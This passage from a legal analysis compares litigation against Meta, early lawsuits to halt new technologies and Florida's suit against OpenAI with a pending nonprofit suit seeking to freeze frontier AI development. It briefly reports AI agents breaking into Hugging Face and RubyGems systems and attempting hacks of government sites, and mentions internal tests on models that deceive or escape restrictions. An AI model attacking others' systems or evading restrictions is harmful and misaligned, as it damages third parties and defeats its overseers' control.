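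The jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, assigning 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. It added $3 million in punitive damages, for a total of $6 million. The verdict did not require either company to change anything, and $6 million is a trivial sum for Meta and Google, so one campaigner went too far in saying, in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), that the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children is over". The verdict matters because many other plaintiffs can now expect a jury to take similar evidence seriously.

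Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). In June, the judge rejected Meta's and Google's requests to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

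The trial depended on Kuhl's broader view of design. If the appeals court instead prefers Gonzalez Rogers's list, the companies can argue that the jury heard about features it should have ignored. K.G.M. would then have to show that the remaining features were enough to support the verdict.

### School districts and public nuisance

School districts said they had spent money on counsellors and discipline because of the platforms. In June 2024 Kuhl dismissed the districts' claims in her court, partly because their losses were an indirect result of harm to their pupils. But that autumn Gonzalez Rogers let districts sue for negligence and, under most of the state laws at issue, for public nuisance.

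The disagreement matters to the freeze suit because a San Francisco judge could likewise consider the nonprofits' diverted staff time too indirect to count as a special injury. Neither ruling would bind the San Francisco court.

No federal jury has decided a school district's claim yet. The first trial, for Breathitt County Schools in Kentucky, was due in June 2026, but Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled with the district beforehand. The next trial is scheduled for February 2027, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026).

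### The states' federal case

In the states' federal case against Meta, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey alleged that the company had violated their consumer protection laws by misrepresenting the risks to teenagers. California relied on the UCL and its false advertising law. These four and about two dozen other states also accused Meta of violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

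In October 2024, Judge Gonzalez Rogers let much of the case against Meta continue in her opinion on the company's motion to dismiss, which is available on FindLaw. Section 230 limited the claims that Meta's design was unfair, but it did not protect Meta's own statements about safety, even if the danger came partly from other people's posts.

She later denied most of both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*, and planned to use an advisory jury. An advisory jury hears the evidence and gives the judge its opinion, but she makes the final decision, so its members have less power than the jurors in Los Angeles had. The freeze plaintiffs have no right to a jury either, and a California judge would probably see little reason to ask an advisory jury about AI research.

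The two sides disagreed over penalties, which Meta said in a court filing could reach $1.4 trillion. Gonzalez Rogers called that figure unreasonable but said Meta's own estimate of $4 million was "not even a slap on the hand", according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*.

The trial opened on 18 August and lasted just over a week. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profit ahead of safety and judged its designs by how often and how long people used them (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). On 25 August the states showed Francesco Fogu, a design director at Instagram, a 2023 presentation about responding to regulation that he had helped write. One slide contained the sentence "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Fogu said he did not remember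 writing it. Gonzalez Rogers received a settlement at six the next morning.

### The $17 billion settlement

Meta denied liability but agreed to pay the states up to about $17 billion over ten years. About $12 billion of that is guaranteed. The guaranteed payments come to $1.2 billion a year, roughly 2 percent of Meta's 2025 profit of $60 billion. According to the privacy organisation EPIC, Meta owes the rest only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make matching payments.

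The design changes are more relevant to the freeze suit than the money. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a default block on access between midnight and 6 a.m., also subject to a parent's decision;
- no notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours;
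- no display of how many likes or reactions a post has received;
- an option to see a feed without personalised recommendations;
- no filters that imitate the results of cosmetic surgery.

Meta must also improve its age checks, remove children under 13 and respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports about harmful content within six hours. The attorney general says that if other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the nightly block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The Daily Journal instead reports that these stricter limits take effect after five years.

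Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in the families' cases that Section 230 blocked design claims over the lack of time limits and nightly blocks, the first two items on the list. She might not have been able to order Meta to adopt them after a trial, but Meta could agree to them. The tobacco companies had similarly accepted marketing limits that the First Amendment might have prevented a court from ordering.

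Gonzalez Rogers asked the lawyers how teenagers might get around the controls and what would happen to those whose parents would not or could not supervise them. She also doubted that competitors outside the case would ever trigger the extra payments. But she said she would not prolong such complicated litigation "for a tweak", and entered the agreement as a court judgment that day.

Meta's agreed limits on teen social media use are enforceable in court, unlike a company policy. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), an independent auditor can examine Meta's data, systems and records and talk to its staff. The auditor reports to a committee of attorneys general and publishes summaries. A similar arrangement could work for AI testing, where outsiders now depend heavily on what developers choose to show them.

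Even detailed settlement terms can be disputed. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* quotes the definition of a banned filter, which covers changes to a face that "cannot be achieved without cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup techniques". Lawyers could dispute what counts as extreme makeup, but they can look at the picture. They would have much less evidence in a dispute over whether one AI model is more capable than another.

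Florida stayed out of the multistate settlement, and its attorney general called the deal a "weak payoff attempt", according to Eastman (2026) in *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*. New Mexico had already taken its own case to trial.

### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. Investigators had opened accounts for fictional children and recorded the sexual messages and images those accounts received. Torrez alleged that Meta had misled the public about these dangers and its platforms' effects on mental health. Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused to dismiss the case but removed Zuckerberg as a defendant.

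The trial had two phases because the state made two types of claim. A jury heard the consumer protection claims first and imposed the $375 million penalty in March. Biedscheid then considered the public nuisance claim without a jury, and on 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. The money will go to an abatement programme for young people's mental health, according to *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay* (Lopez, 2026).

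Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories, with psychological harm to children as the pollution. That comparison helps plaintiffs because it presents Meta as the operator of something it still controls, unlike the paint makers in Rhode Island, who no longer controlled their product.

The judge limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and ordered warnings, better age checks and restrictions on AI chatbots. He also told Meta to hide like counts, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). A state judge has already used public nuisance law to restrict an AI product, though only on Meta's platforms and for children in New Mexico.

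Although the state won the trial, Biedscheid let Meta keep autoplay, endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations, the features at the centre of the addiction claims. He thought that removing them from Meta alone would harm the company because other platforms use them too. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was disappointed because she considers these features an important cause of problematic use.

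The AI companies could make the same complaint about a freeze that let competitors continue. The nonprofits have partly answered it by suing five leading developers at once, whereas New Mexico sued fewer companies. But developers not named in the suit could gain far more from a halt in their rivals' research than TikTok would gain if Instagram lost autoplay.

Brooke Istook, Heat Initiative's president, welcomed the order because a court would now be "checking the homework of these companies". The court has little to check so far, since Biedscheid set no deadline and Meta said it would appeal. Age checks will be hard to introduce. ABC News reported that federal child privacy law prevents the court from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13, even to verify their age. Meta would also have to identify which users are in New Mexico, probably from their internet addresses,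 which works reasonably well but not perfectly.

Investors seemed unconcerned by the combined $942 million in judgments, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). In September, a jury in a separate New Mexico case found that Meta had violated the state's consumer law 43,899,725 times by misleading Facebook users about privacy, hate speech and other matters. The law allowed up to $5,000 for each violation, or nearly $219.5 billion in total. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion in October, about $570 per violation.

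Meta argued that the state had not shown that a single New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. That defence would be strong against a private claim for damages, but it is weaker when a state seeks penalties for deception, because many consumer laws let an attorney general punish a misleading statement without identifying anyone it harmed. The freeze plaintiffs do not have this advantage. Torrez expected an appeal that could last three or four years, with interest accruing at 15 percent a year. Mathew had not yet decided whether to appoint an independent monitor.

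### Internal documents and whistleblowers

The litigation began with internal documents that became public before any court obtained them. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages, and *The Wall Street Journal* published articles based on them in 2021. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. A bipartisan investigation followed and led to the states' lawsuit.

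Discovery then gave the plaintiffs far more material. EPIC says that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which showed that the company understood the risks of its designs. Meta has good arguments about some of this material. Its researchers often asked teenagers what they believed about their own lives, and those answers do not prove that Instagram caused their problems. A company that studies harm also seems more responsible than one that avoids the subject. But even if the research did not prove causation, jurors could use it to decide whether Meta's public statements were honest.

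In October 2025, a judge in a case brought by the District of Columbia found that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers about limiting or removing findings. Gonzalez Rogers also raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege at the August settlement hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

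AI developers should expect similar requests. They run many internal tests on whether models deceive people, escape restrictions or help with hacking, and plaintiffs would want the results along with any discussion of whether to publish them. Companies may well respond by testing less or by sending every finding through a lawyer. A judge can discourage this by treating careful testing as evidence in a company's favour, but that may not reassure cautious lawyers.

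### Changes Meta made on its own

Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024, before any of the lawsuits had reached a verdict. These accounts are private by default, restrict messages from strangers, filter some sensitive content and let parents set time limits. Meta cites the changes as evidence that it takes safety seriously.

Child-safety experts and some former employees have called the features little more than window dressing, according to Ortutay and Chan. The settlement suggests that the critics had a point, at least about limiting screen time. The states would have had less reason to insist on a limit that only a parent can lift if voluntary reminders and optional controls had been enough.

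The lawsuits were probably one of several reasons for the earlier changes, but how much they contributed is unclear. Meta was also facing bad publicity, new state laws and pressure from Congress, and it introduced Teen Accounts almost a year after the states sued. Only the settlement gave someone outside the company the power to check the controls and complain to a court if they failed.

### A nonprofit's case in Washington, D.C.

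Families and governments brought most of these suits, but *Consumer Federation of America v. Meta* is closer to the freeze suit because a nonprofit is suing under a consumer protection law. It sued in the District of Columbia, where the law lets a public interest organisation sue on behalf of consumers if those consumers could have brought the suit themselves and the organisation has a sufficient connection to their interests.

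The District's highest court read that rule broadly in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel* (2021), a case about meat advertised as natural, and held that the animal welfare group did not need an injury of its own to sue. Local courts in the District can allow this because the federal Constitution's limits on standing do not bind them, and the District's council had deliberately permitted such suits.

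Under that approach, the Consumer Federation of America does not have to calculate how many staff hours it lost because of Meta, while the freeze plaintiffs may have to make a similar calculation under Proposition 64. Suing in the District instead would not solve all the freeze plaintiffs' problems, because the District's law is aimed at unfair or deceptive trade practices towards consumers, and someone whose server an AI agent attacks may never have bought anything from the agent's developer.

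### How the freeze suit differs

K.G.M. could describe her childhood to a jury. Her lawyers could compare her hours on Instagram with her medical records, and Meta's lawyers could point to other explanations. In the freeze suit, nobody can testify to losing control of a future AI system. Hugging Face's engineers could describe the July break-in, but their evidence would not show what a more capable model will do in 2028.

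The state cases are a better comparison because attorneys general did not have to base them on harm to one child. Biedscheid found a nuisance across a whole population and ordered changes to prevent more of the same harm. But he had heard evidence about children the platforms had already hurt.

The litigation also took a long time to get results. Families and school districts began filing the federal cases in 2022, and the first jury verdicts came in 2026. Meta has appealed or plans to appeal every large judgment against it. The states obtained enforceable changes sooner by settling, but they could threaten about $1.4 trillion in theoretical penalties when they negotiated, and the nonprofits have no penalties to threaten.

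Under Meta's deal, the restrictions tighten and the payments rise if competitors accept similar terms, which gives Meta some protection against losing users to a less careful rival. AI developers could agree to something similar, with modest limits that become stricter if other developers accept them too. This would let a company accept restrictions without having to stop alone.

Fogu's slide supports the nonprofits' decision to seek an order instead of money. A company may decide that a fine is an acceptable cost, and Meta can afford $1.2 billion a year, but contempt of court is harder to budget for. However, the orders and settlements against Meta let it keep developing Instagram as long as it changed particular features for particular users. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be an order about how it tests and supervises its agents. A freeze would instead limit how capable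 the whole system can become, and a developer can't simply switch off that capability for some users and keep it for everyone else.

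## Lawsuits to stop a technology before it does harm

In May 1984 a federal judge stopped two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, from treating a row of potatoes with genetically altered bacteria. The test would have been the first deliberate release of an engineered organism into the environment, and the bacteria had not hurt anyone. Smokers, children exposed to lead paint and teenage Instagram users had already been injured when their lawyers went to court, so the potato case is closer to what the freeze plaintiffs want. Later plaintiffs asked federal judges to stop the Large Hadron Collider in Europe and to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii. Judges dismissed both complaints but allowed the plaintiff in the OpenAI case to revise his.

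### Engineered bacteria in a potato field

Some bacteria that live on crops help frost to form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos had altered such bacteria to stop them doing this, and hoped the new kind would displace the natural one and lengthen the growing season. To test the bacteria outdoors, they needed permission from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded genetic research at their university. NIH had banned all releases of genetically altered organisms in 1976 but let its director make exceptions from 1978. In 1982 its advisory committee backed the experiment 7–5, and the director asked for more thought. The scientists then cut the test sites from six to one, and the committee approved the new plan 19–0.

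The Foundation on Economic Trends, a nonprofit run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, and several others sued in September 1983. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the consequences of "major Federal actions" that could significantly affect the environment. An agency can start with a short environmental assessment, but it must write a full environmental impact statement if the effects could be significant. The act does not stop an agency from approving something risky, as long as the agency has studied the risk first.

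The Berkeley test was planned for about 25 May 1984, according to the trial court's opinion in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984). Judge John Sirica halted it the week before and also barred NIH from approving any other release. In *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, kept the order against the test but lifted the wider ban.

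NIH had warned in 1976 that engineered organisms might escape and multiply. But its record on the Berkeley test covered escape in a single sentence, which a reviewer had taken almost word for word from the scientists' own application. The reviewer acknowledged that insects or wind might carry some bacteria away but said few would survive. Nobody at NIH had considered what the survivors might do. The appeals judges did not find, or need to find, that the bacteria were dangerous. Under the rules of the time, highly uncertain effects counted in favour of a full study, so NIH could not justify skipping one by calling the effects unknown. The judges held that the wider ban went too far because NIH might still review later experiments properly.

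The university argued that a court could not stop it under a law that applied only to federal agencies. The judges replied that the university could not lawfully go ahead without a valid federal approval. The judges' reasoning would not work against an AI developer, which can train a model without any agency's approval.

Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but was annoyed by it. He thought the scientists had good reason to vote 19–0, since similar bacteria already lived in the wild, and that a study would mainly calm the public. He also complained that the foundation had ignored NIH's invitation to comment and then delayed a "vital experiment" by suing.

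Lindow's team treated its potatoes at Tulelake, near the Oregon border, on 29 April 1987, almost three years later than planned. Advanced Genetic Sciences had sprayed similar bacteria on strawberries five days earlier. Neither test did any known damage, so MacKinnon seems to have been right about the risk. This doesn't make the majority wrong, because it had only told NIH to check the risk.

Rifkin's group had less success afterwards. A judge refused to extend the order to private companies' proposals, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported. In March 1986, another court upheld an Environmental Protection Agency permit for a test of altered bacteria, according to the law reporter ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

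A case about an Army laboratory in Utah had a more mixed result. ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985) reports that the judge found the Army's assessment of the building work inadequate. But the Army had only "contemplated" testing engineered germs there, not proposed it, so the judge considered a study of those tests too speculative. A court could similarly distinguish between a training run that an AI company has scheduled and a system it might build in 2030.

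### Black holes and the Large Hadron Collider

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in March 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or set off one of two other runaway processes. CERN, the European laboratory that built the machine, had published a safety review that found no basis for concern.

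Wagner and Sancho relied on the same environmental statute as Rifkin. Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed their case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, on 26 September 2008, sixteen days after CERN sent the first beam around the collider. She held that the American role was too small to count as a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and it could attend meetings of CERN's council but not vote. The plaintiffs also cited Europe's precautionary principle, which she rejected because it was not part of American law. She did not decide whether the collider was safe. She wrote that Congress had not meant the statute to bring this scientific debate into federal court.

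Wagner appealed and lost in 2010. The Ninth Circuit ruled that he lacked standing, in a short decision reprinted in full in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). The judges said that Wagner had alleged "potential adverse consequences" at most, and that a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. They also reasoned that the lack of an American impact statement would not cause the destruction of the Earth. CERN controlled the collider, and it was not a party to the case because nobody had properly served it with the complaint.

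The judges applied the same test to a claim that the world could end as they would have applied to a claim of minor damage. They did not discuss whether a bigger disaster should need less proof.

### A small chance of losing everything

Between the two rulings, Eric Johnson, a law professor at the University of North Dakota, considered what a judge should do if a doomsday claim got past the procedural obstacles (*The Black Hole Case*, 2009). He thought one might, and listed intelligent machines among the likely subjects.

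American courts rarely forbid something just because it is risky, partly because the police or a regulator usually deals with the risk first. But Johnson found a useful exception in *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946). A Kentucky mining company was removing the coal pillars that held up its tunnels, and a railway feared landslides onto its track. The trial judge refused to stop the work because a slide would kill people only if it coincided with a passing train. The appeals court reversed him, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

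This sentence strongly supports the freeze plaintiffs, but it can't be literally true, or the court would have had to stop the trains as well. The facts were also easier than those of the AI case. The trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip, with only the timing uncertain, and everyone understood the danger of rock falling on a train. In the AI case, the experts disagree about whether and how a loss of control would happen.

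Johnson then tried cost-benefit analysis. Under a formula from negligence law, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any precaution. Two physicists had written that the collider posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever". A judge could read that as a probability of zero or of one in a trillion, and the formula would give opposite answers.

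Using finite numbers did not work much better. Richard Posner, a federal judge known for applying economics to law, had worked through the figures for a smaller collider on Long Island. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with others that seemed just as reasonable.

| Over ten years | Posner's figures | Johnson's variation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the research | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
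| Cost of building and running the collider | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Loss if humanity died out | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Chance of that happening | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance multiplied by loss | $500 million | $180 million |
| Net result | $100 million loss | $1.1 billion gain |

Posner had valued a life at only $50,000, reasoning that people pay little to avoid tiny risks. Johnson objected that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was. At the more usual $5 million per life, six billion deaths would cost $30 quadrillion, so avoiding even a one-in-a-million chance of them would be worth $30 billion.

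Johnson concluded that the method clarifies little, which is fair for a one-in-a-million risk. It may be more useful for AI, because the probabilities people quote are much higher. Even at Johnson's lower value for humanity, a 1 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of $1.8 trillion. The parties would then argue mostly about whether the 1 percent is credible and how much a freeze would reduce it.

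### When the experts may be wrong

A judge cannot check the physics of black holes, and Johnson thought the usual ways of screening expert witnesses would fail too. Courts look for theories that scientists can test, but testing this one meant taking the risk that the lawsuit was meant to prevent. Courts also look for general acceptance among scientists, but Wagner was challenging the judgment of the particle physicists themselves.

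Johnson borrowed part of his answer from three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. They pointed out that an expert's probability is correct only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an expert puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the expert's argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The second half of the formula then comes to one in 10 million, a hundred times the expert's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. The weak point is the estimate of the risk if the argument fails, which is usually a guess.

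Physicists had made such mistakes. When American scientists calculated the yield of Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test, they left out one form of lithium, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the expected 5. In one safety paper on the Long Island collider, physicists calculated that, under one set of assumptions, the chance of destroying the Earth was at most one in 5,000. They called this "a comfortable margin of error", then revised the paper after a Cambridge physicist criticised it.

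Judges can't settle the science, so Johnson wanted them to examine the scientists, for example by asking how new the theory is, whether dissent would damage someone's career and how often the safety argument has changed. CERN's argument had changed twice. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. After theorists found that the new collider might make one, the argument became that any black hole would evaporate. When a respected physicist questioned that, CERN relied on the survival of eight white dwarf stars.

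This approach suits AI litigation fairly well, because companies have to hand over that kind of evidence in discovery. But it only measures how far to trust a safety claim and doesn't estimate how likely the disaster is. CERN's shifting arguments looked bad in 2009, but the collider has since run for years without harming anyone. Johnson took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider. He also saw the opposite danger, that if judges halted anything too complicated for them to follow, frivolous objectors could block any difficult research.

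### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, spent two years trying to get AI safety legislation through the state legislature. In May 2025 he gave up and sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. He asked the court to bar the company's products from Hawaii until it showed it had comprehensive safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he called this a pause, not a permanent ban. He said he was asking only for measures OpenAI had itself endorsed, such as devoting 20 percent of its resources to safety research.

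Hunt sued under state law for public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn, negligent design and breach of the public trust doctrine, which protects Hawaii's natural resources. OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

Judge Jill Otake dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) on 17 September without reaching that argument, because Hunt lacked standing. A federal plaintiff who fears a future injury must show that it is "certainly impending". Otake italicised the verbs in the complaint that expressed uncertainty: AI *could* eliminate professional jobs, *may* misrepresent Hawaiian culture, *might* affect military infrastructure. Hunt also had not shown that any of this would affect him differently from his neighbours. He argued that Hawaii's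 state courts accept expertise like his in AI safety as a basis for standing, but Otake answered that federal courts are stricter.

Otake also doubted that the order would help, since other companies with comparable systems could keep operating in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the US Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though other countries would go on emitting them. Otake said that case was different because Congress had specifically authorised challenges of that type. She quoted a California federal judge who told another group of worried plaintiffs, in *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

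Otake rejected the public trust claim for good because that doctrine binds the state, not private companies. She let Hunt rewrite the other four claims, which he did in October, when he again asked for an injunction. OpenAI replied that his fears were still not an injury, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

### Why only the potato case succeeded

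Rifkin's group won with the least frightening of the three scenarios, a plague of frost-resistant bacteria that nobody expected to end the world. A statute helped by requiring NIH to study the danger, so the judges could rule without deciding how likely the danger was. Under the statute, uncertainty also helped the plaintiffs, because Rifkin had only to prove that NIH had not studied the danger. He did not have to prove that harm was coming, as Wagner and Hunt did.

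The same difference appears in a later case about an engineered virus vaccine. According to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng*, the foundation had standing to claim that the government had hindered its work of informing the public by not following the environmental statute, but it lost on that claim. It lacked standing on its other claims because it could not show that the vaccine would injure it.

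The Berkeley order was also narrow, covering one experiment until NIH completed one assessment. But a modest request is not enough to win. Hunt also asked for a conditional pause, but no law required OpenAI to meet the condition. Wagner relied on the same statute as Rifkin, but the agency he sued did not control the machine.

Even Rifkin's case would be harder to win today. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a dispute over genetically engineered alfalfa, the US Supreme Court held that a missing environmental study does not automatically justify an injunction. In 2025 the Court told judges to defer more to agencies on what such studies should cover.

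AI has no close equivalent of the environmental statute. A new data centre may need permits and an environmental review, but these cover its water, power and noise, not what the models inside it can do. Florida's request for outside oversight of OpenAI's new models is closer to the Berkeley order than the freeze is, because a company could comply with it and keep operating.

### What the freeze plaintiffs have that Wagner and Hunt did not

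The freeze plaintiffs sued in a California state court, which lets them avoid the federal standing test that both men failed. They rely on the loss of staff time already spent, which is easier to prove than a disaster that has not happened.

The San Francisco court has already ordered an AI company to prevent a future harm. In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn told OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend alleged that he had used the chatbot to harass her and would do so again. Because the order concerned one man's account and the risk to one woman, Kahn did not have to predict how a technology would develop.

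The break-in at Hugging Face also gives the freeze plaintiffs a past harm to allege, which Hunt lacked. Otake's italics suggest that this matters a lot. But a court can accept past damage and still refuse a ban, as in *Brennan v. Gellick* (1892), a New York case that Johnson describes. A builder's blasting had badly damaged the property next door. The judge would not forbid it, because treating blasting as unlawful in itself would "put an end to all public improvements". He invited the neighbour to come back with evidence that irreparable harm was likely. A San Francisco judge could likewise refuse the freeze for now and leave the plaintiffs free to return.

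The companies' own warnings are a less certain advantage. Hunt quoted them too, including Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, and Otake noted that OpenAI did not seem to deny that AI carries risks. Neither point changed the outcome, because an executive's fear for humanity does not show that a particular plaintiff is about to be injured.

The warnings should count for more if the court gets to weigh the evidence. CERN's scientists insisted that their machine was safe, so a judge would have had to side with a few outsiders against nearly the whole profession. In the freeze suit, a judge could rely on statements by the defendants' own leaders and researchers to find that a serious risk exists. The companies might answer that their executives exaggerate the danger because it makes the technology sound powerful and therefore attractive to investors. But they would then be telling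 a judge that their leaders' safety warnings were partly salesmanship, which few companies would want to do while selling shares to the public.

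## State lawsuits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more states sued in October, and California sued in November. The tobacco litigation grew more slowly at first, with only a handful of states joining Mississippi in the first year and a half. But all ten states are suing one AI company, mostly over what its chatbot told people, and only some of them are asking a court to restrict what the company develops.

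### Florida's complaint

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman in rural Highlands County. He wants to hold Altman personally liable for decisions such as releasing the model GPT-4o without enough safety review. According to his *Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT aided mass shooters, encouraged suicides and got teenagers addicted, while OpenAI advertised it as safe for families.

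Uthmeier makes ten claims. Four fall under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's counterpart to the UCL, and five are standard claims about a careless, defective or falsely advertised product. The tenth is public nuisance, which he defines as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". This definition is very broad, but the claim relies on the conduct alleged in the other nine, so it would probably fail if they all did. By contrast, the nonprofits in the freeze suit rely on a nuisance to establish unfair competition.

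Uthmeier brings up extinction only to argue that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, which is one test for a defective design. He says that OpenAI and Altman believed their technology could end humanity and released ChatGPT anyway. A jury could find the design defective because of deaths in Florida without ever discussing extinction, which makes this case much easier to try than the freeze suit.

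In June, Uthmeier asked for damages, penalties and an order against the practices he called deceptive or unfair. He also wanted OpenAI to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. He did not specifically ask the court to stop the company from developing new models.

### Three months over which court

Uthmeier seems to have expected a fight over moving the case to federal court. He wrote that he was suing only under Florida law and disclaimed any federal claim. But one of his four consumer protection claims depends on whether OpenAI broke a federal statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. He argued that violating the federal act is also an unfair practice under Florida law.

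The defendants moved the case to federal court anyway. A federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026), published on 14 September. The ruling doesn't bind a judge in California, but it is mildly encouraging for the freeze plaintiffs because it shows that a state-law claim can rely on a federal statute and still be heard in state court.

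A company also cannot remove a state's case to federal court on the ground that the two sides are citizens of different states, because a state is not a citizen of any state. Removal delayed Florida's case by about three months, compared with roughly six years for the California counties suing oil companies.

### The request to stop new models

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary one. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describes what he wants the court to stop OpenAI from doing:

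- developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT;
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
- making ChatGPT seem human, for example by having it use first-person language;
- prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Only the first item concerns AI development, and OpenAI could still build more capable models if the guardrails were in place. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* calls them "third-party" guardrails. A judge would have to decide who the third party should be and what the guardrails must prevent.

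Most of Uthmeier's evidence for this request dates from after June. It includes the July attack on Hugging Face, an attack on RubyGems (a service that programmers use to share code) and attempted hacks of US government websites. He also cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the agents are, but it suggests that the well-known attacks were not isolated.

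Uthmeier uses Altman's public support for slowing down to argue his case. He argues in the motion that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Ulysses asked his sailors to do so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. In a video, Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if Altman had meant what he said.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Axios that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and repeated that the company wanted industry-wide policies. This is a reasonable answer to the mast argument, because a company can support a slowdown that includes its rivals and oppose one that applies only to itself. It is a weaker answer to the evidence about the agents, because any danger OpenAI's tests pose to other people's computers doesn't depend on how safe Google's tests are.

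OpenAI's lawyers will probably also object that the request does not match the lawsuit. The June complaint is about harm to people who use ChatGPT in Florida, and Uthmeier filed it before the July attack. A court normally ties a temporary injunction to the claims in the complaint, so he may have to amend it. The allegation in the June complaint that best supports his request is that OpenAI said it tested ChatGPT adequately while undermining safety to make money. That could justify an order about testing models before Floridians use them. It would be harder to use it to justify an order covering research in San Francisco that may never lead to a product.

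The ban on minors fits the complaint much better. The judge could grant that part and refuse the rest, much as the New Mexico judge accepted some of the state's requested changes to Instagram and rejected others. There is no ruling in the latest reports on the motion, from the end of September.

### OpenAI's training pause

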